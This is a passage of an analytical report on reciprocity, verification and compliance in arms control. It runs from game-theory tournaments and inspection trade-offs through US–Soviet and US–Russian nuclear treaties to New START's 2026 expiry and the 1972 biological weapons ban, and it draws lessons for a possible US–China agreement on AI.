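Threatening to end all cooperation over a single breach is crude, and carrying out the threat hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting experts to submit computer programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. As he recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the first tournament had 14 entries, and the simplest, tit-for-tat, won. Submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

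Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, but it won on total points because it got so many other programs to cooperate. The top eight programs in the first tournament all never cheated first. How much to forgive was less clear. A program that retaliates only after two breaches in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second, where other entries exploited it.

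Unlike the programs, which always knew what their opponents had done, governments often do not know. Suppose two countries both play tit-for-tat and one mistakes an accident for a breach. It retaliates, the other retaliates in response, and they keep alternating. Each earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 4. Another error may end the feud or lead both to cheat constantly. If the two sides are as likely to mistake compliance for cheating as the reverse, their long-run average is 2.5, however rare the mistakes are. If they only mistake compliance for cheating, which seems closer to how suspicious rivals behave, they eventually earn 1 each per round.

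Forgiving some breaches can stop such a feud by giving the other side a chance to return to compliance, but it also weakens deterrence. If a government forgives a fraction *g* of breaches, its rival does better by complying only when *d* × (1 − *g*) is at least 0.25. Forgiving one breach in five raises the minimum *d* from 0.25 to about 0.31. Forgiving more than three in four makes cheating the better choice for any rival, however patient.

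The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is far too forgiving when other countries violate agreements. It says American officials avoid calling out violations to protect negotiations, and keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. The US withdrawal from a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 partly supports this, since the United States had announced Russia's breach five years earlier. But the United States did eventually leave, so a rival could not count on its patience lasting forever.

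### Starting from distrust

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, which is little help to two countries that are already racing. For that situation, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side announce a series of small conciliatory steps and carry out each one on schedule, whether or not the rival has responded. The first side would invite the rival to reciprocate in whatever way it chose, and would take larger steps if the rival did so. Throughout, the first side would keep enough force to defend itself and give a limited response to any attempt to exploit the steps. A series that continues on schedule is harder for a suspicious rival to dismiss as a trick than a single gesture is.

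Under the same payoffs, this might be worth trying. When both sides are racing, a government that restrains itself alone for one round loses 1 point. If the rival responds and both then comply for good, the government gains 3 points in every later round. With a *d* of 0.5, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least one in three. With a *d* of 0.9, about 4 percent is enough. Osgood's steps would also be much smaller than a full round of restraint, which would limit the loss if they fail. But a step small enough to be safe may be too small to convince the rival.

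The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value in a clear sequence, as when two armies swap prisoners. Under diffuse reciprocity, states follow general standards of conduct and expect others to do so over time, without keeping an exact account. Diffuse reciprocity is less prone to feuds, but a state that relies on it is easier to exploit, so rivals with little trust tend to insist on specific exchanges. They then have to agree on what counts as equal. Two countries can match one missile against another, but it is much less obvious what China should give in return for looser chip controls.

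### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom agree to limit arms, which is puzzling if frequent inspection can expose cheating and both sides would save money by not arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that states avoid such agreements because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. In each round, the arming state succeeds with some probability, and the other side notices a failed attempt with some probability. If these are 10 and 50 percent, the breach comes to light 55 percent of the time: 10 percent because the new weapons appear, and half of the remaining 90 percent because monitors catch the work in progress. An agreement must then satisfy two requirements:

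- **Transparency:** the chance of detection has to be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by arming more effectively, than keep the agreement.

No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. Without this conflict, some level of imperfect inspection would always work in the model. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

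Coe and Vaynman tested the argument against negotiators' records from three periods. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The most contested sites included his palaces and the offices of a security service that had both hidden the weapons programmes and guarded him personally. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off. That may go too far, since Washington had long wanted Saddam gone, but the case does show how a government's efforts to protect itself can be mistaken for hiding weapons.

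Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count the hulls, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Factories for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required close inspection. Britain refused inspection, partly because it would have revealed how few military supplies the country had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

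During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when they could protect other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman selected these cases to cover different periods and weapons, and the arms races in them account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented. There is also little evidence from the Soviet side. Even so, the interwar comparison is persuasive because the same governments, in the same years, accepted limits on one kind of weapon and rejected them on others.

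Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it was complying, though each side would have to believe that its rival had not planted spies among the inspectors. Better satellites and sensors also help by reducing the need to let inspectors in. Open societies are easier to watch from outside, which makes agreements between them easier but puts an open state at a disadvantage against a closed one. During the Cold War, the United States pressed for inspections partly because it already revealed more about itself than the Soviet Union did.

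### When civilian and military uses overlap

Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so states' ability to limit a technology depends less on whether it is dual-use than on how easily an outsider can recognise the military version and how widely armed forces and companies use the technology. Monitors must look more closely when the military version is hard to recognise, and they will see more of a state's other military and commercial activity when the technology is widely used.

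| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits are easiest | Warships and aircraft: states watch from outside or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Uranium enrichment: states can accept close inspection | Satellites since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons: limits usually fail |

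Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only close inspection can rule out cheating. But inspecting such a plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or codes, and many governments have accepted these inspections.

Anti-satellite weapons were harder to restrict. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979. The Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to wreck it. Inspections might have resolved the dispute, but satellites already served so many military purposes that inspecting them would have revealed a great deal about both countries' militaries. Worsening relations were also an obstacle, but further talks in the 1980s ran into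 the same technical problem.

AI resembles satellites more than uranium, because the same model can repair software or attack it, and soldiers and companies are using AI for more and more tasks. A general limit on AI capability therefore looks very difficult. Rules of conduct are easier to check, because states can observe the effects without examining every system that might cause them. However, states can respond only after the harm has happened. "AI" may also be too broad a category for this kind of reasoning, since a very large data centre is much easier to find than a copied model.

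Governments can sometimes make compliance easier to verify by restricting civilian use as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned motor vehicles altogether, which would have been simple to verify. No government would have accepted such a ban, and the same problem arises with AI wherever a verifiable rule would also forbid much of the technology's ordinary use.

### Retaliation in wartime

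Morrow's research on the laws of war is a large test of whether retaliation in kind supports rules in practice. He and his assistants examined interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion, around 1900, to the 1991 Gulf War. For each pair of enemies, they rated each state's compliance toward the other over the whole war on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. The four ratings ranged from no reported violations to frequent major ones. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance and 6 percent received the worst rating.

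Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than half of 1,066 comparisons, a state complied at the same level as its opponent, and in over 90 percent the two were within one level of each other. A brutal war might make both sides behave badly without either one retaliating, so Morrow adjusted for the intensity of the fighting, relative power and type of government. He also used a statistical technique designed to separate each side's effect on the other. The link between the two sides' behavior remained, and it was 28 to 162 percent stronger when both states had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was worst when only one had ratified it.

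In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference for other states. In his 2009 draft, however, when both sides had ratified a treaty, retaliation was about as strong for other states as for democracies. China's signature on an AI agreement might therefore reveal little by itself about what China would do, but signatures from both sides could still make retaliation more predictable.

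States complied best on chemical weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes much of this difference to who can break the rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. When individuals break a rule, the enemy has trouble telling a government's policy from a failure of discipline, and the two sides can start a feud, as two tit-for-tat players can. The practical drawbacks of gas as a weapon probably also explain some of the difference. If Morrow is right, rules on acts that only governments can order should last longer than rules that any AI company or hacker could break.

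Violations often came early. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had an estimated chance of nearly five in six of committing its own first violation within five days. The dates alone cannot prove that these second violations were reprisals.

Morrow also looked at 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations surprisingly early. In at least 11, he judged that breaking the rule favored the violator even if the victim retaliated. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to do the same, and Japan used poison gas against China, which had none. These cases fit the algebra well, although Morrow himself judged who stood to gain.

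Morrow found no regular pattern of states answering a violation on one subject with a violation on another. This gives some reason to hope that a dispute over one rule can leave the others intact, but he considers the evidence weak, and states at peace may behave differently.

The data have other limits. Each score covers an entire war, so we can't tell from it who did what in response to whom. Where both sides complied, nobody can tell whether they feared retaliation or would have held back anyway. Responses seldom matched the original violation closely, and Morrow says the process is not tit-for-tat.

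In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, Chilton finds the statistical tests hard to follow. He adds that nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties, so ratification is no longer strong evidence of a state's intentions, especially if others pressed the state to sign. Chilton's clearest illustration of reciprocity is Germany in the Second World War, where about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Russian prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi racial ideology could account for much of that difference, which weakens the example.

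Since 1945 the law of war has moved away from open retaliation. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* explains that the states that revised the Geneva Conventions removed reprisals and a clause that had made obligations depend on every party in a war being bound. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that compliance still depends on mutual expectations, whatever the wording of the treaties. These positions are compatible, because a treaty can forbid revenge against prisoners while commanders still care how the enemy treats captured soldiers from their own side.

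### Three great powers in peacetime

Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, studied reciprocity between great powers that were not at war with one another. They used records of how cooperative or hostile the three countries were towards each other to test whether one country's behaviour helped to predict another's. They found a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine (a government's tendency to keep doing what it did before). One country might respond strongly to another without receiving a similar response, and relations between any two affected the third. Their book *Three-Way Street* covers about four decades of these relations.

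This supports Osgood's preference for a series of steps. If routine drives much of a government's behaviour, a single concession may go unanswered because ministries are slow to change course. It is also a reason not to assume that Washington and Beijing will respond to each other equally. However, Goldstein and Freeman studied a period when China was much weaker than it is now and the Soviet Union still existed.

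The results of tests for reciprocity depend on how researchers divide up time. Klinenberg (2025) gives the example of an earlier study of daily deaths in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found no predictable cycle of tit-for-tat violence. A government may wait weeks for a convenient time to retaliate, and a test that covers only the next few days will miss the response. Weekly or monthly totals, however, can hide who acted first. Failing to find reciprocity in such data is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

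### Questions for any agreement

The theory and the historical evidence suggest several questions to ask about any proposed rule between the United States and China:

- How much could a cheat gain before the other side found out?
- Would the victim still be able to retaliate, and would its leaders be willing to?
- What would monitors learn besides whether the other side was complying?
- Could each government tell a deliberate breach from an accident, or from the act of a company it did not control?
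- Do both governments expect the relationship to last long enough for future cooperation to matter?

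## US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear limits, 1963 to 2026

The nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, is the longest test of reciprocal rules between great powers. From 1963 to 2026, they agreed on rules for parts of their arms race and kept competing in whatever the rules didn't cover. Some of these rules had no inspections, while others had officers from one country count warheads at the other's bases.

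### The test moratorium and the 1963 ban

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests, and by early November all three had stopped testing. They had signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It exploded a bomb within days and more than 50 in about two months, including the largest in history.

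A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have begun work during the pause. The United States conducted an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet resumption was a breakout, a rapid move past an agreed limit before the other side can catch up. It discredited unwritten promises, though it did not decide the arms race. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

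Talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell from small earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. In July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbade explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

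The United States and the Soviet Union have never openly broken that ban, although some underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders. Both countries kept testing underground. The United States conducted 815 of its 1,030 tests there and the Soviet Union 496 of its 715, and the great majority of these underground tests came after 1963. The treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. China refused to join, called the treaty a fraud and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

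### What the 1972 agreements capped

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were building missile defences, which worsened the missile race because each side needed more missiles to be sure some would get through. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

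The other agreement, usually known as SALT I, was a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and was building no more, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Each side could add submarine missiles, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by scrapping older launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

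The freeze set unequal limits because the two countries' forces differed. The United States led in bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* noted that the agreement also did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

### The move to multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, allow one missile to send warheads to several separate targets. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, partly as a cheap way to overwhelm Soviet defences, and put them on missiles from 1970. At the end of 1970, its 656 submarine launch tubes held missiles with 656 warheads. Five years later, the same number of tubes held 3,968, according to Norris and Cochran in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

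| | Launchers and bombers, 1973 | Warheads, 1973 | Launchers and bombers, 1985 | Warheads, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2,133 | 9,156 | 1,965 | 11,974 |
| **Soviet Union** | 2,339 | 2,711 | 2,538 | 10,012 |

The number of launchers and bombers changed by less than 10 percent on either side in these 12 years, while the number of Soviet warheads almost quadrupled. The American warhead total had been 4,986 in 1969, so most of its growth came before 1973. These figures are estimates. Norris and Cochran count more warheads than the Pentagon published at the time, but the Pentagon's figures rose in the same way.

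Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep competing in the weapons left out because they expected to win. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. But the advantage was brief. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974 and soon added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, many of which were larger than American ones and could carry more.

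Verification was not the main obstacle to a ban on MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, argues that each side could have monitored a ban on further flight tests without inspections, and that an official advisory committee told Nixon so. This option would have been lost once testing was complete, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose.

MIRVs also made the balance less stable. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile to destroy one. If each carries ten, a single missile can threaten several silos, and both sides have more reason to shoot first in a crisis. The United States was already deploying MIRVs when it signed SALT I, so the agreement did not cause this problem, but it limited what was easier to count and left MIRVs, the more dangerous part of the race, unrestricted. A limit on AI chips could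 have a similar effect if developers responded by working harder on algorithms, which are much harder to observe.

### Checking from outside

Verification of the 1972 agreements relied entirely on national technical means, meaning each state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, and radars and listening posts could follow missile tests. Although both governments treated spying as a hostile act, each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to deliberately hide its own weapons. Several draft treaties on AI now use this language.

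The method succeeded with the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help run a missile defence. Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 their foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. It could safely wait because such a radar takes years to build and is useless as a defence without many more interceptors.

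### Inspectors on the ground

Satellites were not enough to verify limits on smaller, mobile missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty did not require them to destroy the nuclear warheads.

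The two sides first exchanged data on where every missile was. Inspectors then visited the declared sites to confirm the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to check that each closed site stayed closed. For 13 years, each side could also demand up to 185 short-notice visits in total, with a yearly limit of 20 at first, then 15, then 10.

American inspectors also lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Votkinsk was still making a permitted long-range missile that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside, so the Americans measured and X-rayed what came out. This is a practical way to tell a forbidden item from a legal one, but it works only when there are few factories to watch.

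Both governments worried about what inspectors would learn. In 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections of almost any suspect site, then backed away when Moscow appeared ready to accept, because American intelligence agencies and arms makers did not want Soviet inspectors at their own sites. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, which here affected the United States even though it was the more open society.

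The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It counted launchers and assigned each type a fixed number of warheads, which gave an upper limit on each side's warheads without anyone looking inside the launchers. Under these rules, each side had more than 10,000 warheads in 1990 and fewer than 6,000 by the end of 2001.

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, went further and counted the warheads on missiles directly. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out. Each bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 to 20. A typical check worked like this:

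1. Each side declared how many weapons it had and where, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier.
2. It notified the other side when weapons moved. Russia, for example, gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk.
3. Inspectors arrived at a base on short notice, received a list of the warheads on each missile there, and chose one missile.
4. The hosts opened it with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were made.
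5. Satellites watched for anything that did not match the declarations.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, 10 of them at bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead and inspectors chose missiles at random, those ten inspections would probably expose the cheating. The chance that all ten would miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance of exposure in one year and 88 percent over two. Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2022, so cheating on this scale would have added about 50 warheads, which is hardly worth the risk of exposure. The detection odds assume that the cheating side could not steer inspectors away from the altered missiles.

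The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides used all 18 inspections in 2011. By the spring of 2020, they had conducted 328 inspections between them and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Verification became less intrusive in one respect, because permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended with START I and Russia refused to restore it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

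### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest reductions came without a treaty. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind for use on a battlefield or at sea. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads around the world, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked Gorbachev to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

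This closely resembles the announced unilateral steps that Osgood had recommended, except that Bush's first step was large. By the middle of 1992, the American weapons were back in the United States and the Soviet ones were back in Russia, which took less time than negotiators would probably have needed to write a verification system.

The fate of the weapons afterwards is much less certain. The United States carried out its main pledges. Russia said it had carried out most of its own, but American officials later complained that it kept nuclear warheads for some short-range ground forces, which it had promised to eliminate. Nobody has inspected the stockpiles, but outside estimates suggest a very large reduction. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia's non-strategic warheads at about 1,794, with low confidence, whereas estimates for the Soviet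 Union in 1991 run well above 10,000.

Both sides had largely lost interest in nuclear artillery by then, and the Soviet government had its own urgent reason to bring the weapons home. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that announcements can speed up cuts both sides already favour, but weak evidence that a similar exchange could stop a programme either side valued. The lack of verification was also a drawback. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out.

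### The limits come apart

President George W. Bush wanted missile defences against states such as North Korea, so in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. It left in June 2002. Moscow had once said that such a step would justify leaving START I, but Russia stayed in and negotiated another, looser treaty. It did abandon START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. Russia also responded more slowly through its weapons programmes, and Kristensen and colleagues list fear of American missile defences among the motives for its nuclear modernisation.

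The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over compliance. In 2014 the Obama administration said that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty because they could also fire cruise missiles. The right to INF inspections had expired in 2001, so neither side could settle the charges by inspection. The United States left in 2019. American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty did not stop China from building the same class of missile. Debris has since confirmed that Russia has fired the 9M729 in the war in Ukraine.

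New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that Russia blocked their return in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission in November, and that the United States found Russia non-compliant in January 2023. In February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing. He cited Western military support for Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). Russia stopped sending notifications the next month, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports. In June the United States withheld its own in response.

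This was retaliation in kind, but it could not work very well, because Russia's quarrel was about Ukraine and losing American data mattered little by comparison. Both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it may have exceeded them by a small number of warheads for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had put it within one warhead of the ceiling, so even a minor change could have taken it over.

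### After February 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump first called the offer a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he rejected it and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

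For the first time in decades, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that his country would respect the old ceilings "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two sides reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement (RFE/RL).

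Neither side seems to have rushed to exceed the old limits. Kristensen and colleagues judged in the spring that Russia appeared to remain below them. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in July that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, though it was ready to use its reserves. He blamed the United States for the treaty's end, so he had little reason to flatter it. This may be tacit reciprocity, or neither government may have got round to exceeding the limits yet.

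Both countries could exceed the treaty's limits faster than they could build new missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that the United States deploys about 1,770 of its roughly 3,700 stockpiled warheads. Their count is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because it includes bombs at air bases, most of which the treaty did not count. All 400 US land-based missiles carry a single warhead, and the Air Force says it can load more if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Knox warns in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that the two countries could field hundreds of extra weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues estimate a smaller increase for Russia, of up to 60 percent. They expect loading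 to take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles.

Diplomacy has not produced new limits. In September, the Kremlin said US–Russian arms-control talks should have resumed "yesterday" (AsiaOne, *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'*, 2026). At a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

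### Why China stayed outside

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear forces. It argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that they have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. The research institute SIPRI put the Chinese stockpile at about 600 warheads in early 2025, while the other two countries each had thousands. A common ceiling of 1,550 would not have constrained China, and equal percentage cuts would have kept it permanently behind. Inspection is also more dangerous for a small force, because a rival that knows where every missile is might hope to destroy them all.

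The argument weakens as China's arsenal grows, and China has been adding warheads quickly. American opponents of New START said that the treaty kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026). China's buildup had made the treaty harder to keep, even though China had never joined it. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into talks in 2020 and failed. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear matters in November 2023, but the talks did not continue.

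China has consistently refused to negotiate numerical limits on nuclear weapons while in second or third place. This supports Salib's view that it would reject an AI agreement that kept it behind.

### How much the treaties changed

Sceptics say that these agreements mostly recorded what both governments intended to do anyway. SALT I is their best example. The United States had added no long-range missiles since 1967, and it kept the MIRVs it wanted. The American negotiator Richard Burt said in 1989 that the SALT agreements "actually permitted both sides to build up their arms", according to The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990). Even the ABM Treaty constrained the United States little at first, since the country shut its only missile-defence site in 1976, within months of opening it. Critics of New START argued that Russia's forces would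 have shrunk without a treaty, as old missiles wore out.

Other decisions are harder to explain this way. During the SALT I talks, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. Afterwards its total levelled off at 1,587 and fell to 1,398 by 1978. Soviet planners may have meant to stop near 1,587 and switch to better missiles, but the timing suggests that the SALT I freeze had some effect. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including hundreds of SS-20s that were only a few years old.

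In 1985 the United States kept to an arms limit that no law required it to observe. SALT II would have capped each side at 2,250 missiles and bombers, but it never took effect because President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still said they would broadly observe it. In June 1985 the Reagan administration announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay within the treaty's limit on MIRVed missiles, and the USS Sam Rayburn left service that September. Reagan abandoned the limits the next year and accused Moscow of violations.

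The sceptics' contrast is also a little too sharp, because any self-enforcing treaty will look afterwards like a record of what both sides wanted. It matters more whether each side would have wanted the same thing without the other's promise. In 1972 neither government would have left its cities open to attack if the other had been building a large missile defence. It is less clear whether either side's decision to give up nuclear artillery in 1991 depended on the other's promise.

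The expiry of New START should eventually help settle the argument, but nine months is not long enough, because loading extra warheads on land-based missiles takes years. Russia has already stopped publishing data on its forces, with none released since September 2022, and Kristensen and colleagues expect estimates to become less reliable. They add that the American military tends to favour worst-case assumptions, and that the large increase in Russian tactical weapons it predicted five years ago has not happened.

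## The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme that broke it

The SALT I missile limits of 1972 were possible because each side could count the other's silos from space. About six weeks before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a complete ban on biological weapons, though neither could reliably check whether the other was complying. The Soviet government had already approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, and it kept the programme going in secret for about 20 years.

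### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The decision followed the first review of American chemical and biological policy in more than 15 years, according to his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents. The announcement was meant to prepare for an international ban, according to a U.S. State Department history. By the end of 1972, the United States had destroyed its stocks.

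*National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the internal order behind the announcement, limited American work to defence, but it let scientists study the offensive side of germ warfare as far as was needed to design defences.

Negotiators had handled biological and chemical weapons together until July 1969, when Britain submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. Nixon later endorsed the draft's principles in his announcement. The Soviet Union at first opposed separating the two but dropped its objection in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, which it defines largely by purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in types and amounts justified by peaceful or protective purposes.

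The British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the text the Americans and Soviets agreed on dropped both. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and the United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it was giving up the weapons anyway. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

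Nixon's decision also weakened reciprocity. American officials thought germ weapons had little military use and did not want to build them again even if Moscow cheated, so the United States could not deter Soviet cheating by threatening to resume its own programme.

### A weapons programme with a civilian front

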